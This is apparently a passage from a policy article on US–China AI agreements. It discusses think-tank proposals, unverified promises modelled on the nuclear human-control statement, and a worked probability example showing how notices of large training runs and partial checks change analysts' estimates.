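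Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) looks for an agreement both sides would want out of self-interest. Chinese leaders may fear that an AI system an American company built in a hurry could cause chaos in China and threaten the party's rule. The think tank proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The definition would start narrow and could widen later. The two governments published no such definition after their September summit.

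The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post in which Chinese state media asked Washington to separate real dangers from mere technological competition, and to show that any rules would bind American companies equally. Many observers read the post as setting Beijing's conditions for the talks. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second condition, because it has restricted the release of some American models but no Chinese ones. Beijing may disagree, because one of those restrictions, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, was an export control order that limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. Such an order looks more like a measure against other countries than a restraint on an American company.

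### What a promise is worth without checks

Governments could make a promise without verifying each other's compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. By their account, each government had its own reasons to keep people in control of these weapons, so neither's restraint depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the commitment.

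A promise of this kind is worth having if a state would still want to keep it after learning that its rival had broken it. The Center for American Progress argues similarly that even if American laboratories were the only ones to publish their methods for controlling AI, Chinese developers might use them, which would make Chinese models safer for everyone. American companies could lose out if the methods also improved their rivals' products, so they would have to choose carefully what to publish.

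A notice rule is different, because each state reveals something mainly in order to learn about the other. Suppose American analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out a threshold run in the next six months. China then promises to announce any such run but sends no notice. If the analysts think there is a 25 per cent chance that China would hide a run, silence could mean two things:

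- China carried out no run: 40 per cent.
- China carried out a run and hid it: 60 × 0.25 = 15 per cent.

Given the silence, the chance of a hidden run is therefore 15 ÷ 55, or 27 per cent. The promise has reduced the analysts' estimate from 60 to 27 per cent without any inspection. The next table repeats the calculation for analysts who trust China less, and for checks that would expose some hidden runs.

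| How likely China is to hide a run | No promise | Promise without checks | Checks that catch half | Checks that catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 60% | 27% | 16% | 4% |
| **80%** | 60% | 55% | 38% | 11% |

An unverified promise helps most when the two sides already trust each other and so need it least. Under the deeper distrust in the second row, the analysts learn almost nothing from it, but even fairly weak checks make a clear difference. An unverified promise could also do harm if politicians took silence as proof that nothing had happened and stopped looking.

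The two governments could still exchange notices for a year before installing any monitors. Each could check the other's notices against its own satellite data and informants' reports. If China announced a run at Horinger and the cooling fans there stood still throughout, American officials would know something was wrong with the notice. If the notices repeatedly matched the outside evidence, both governments would have a somewhat better reason to let engineers test a monitor inside a real data centre.
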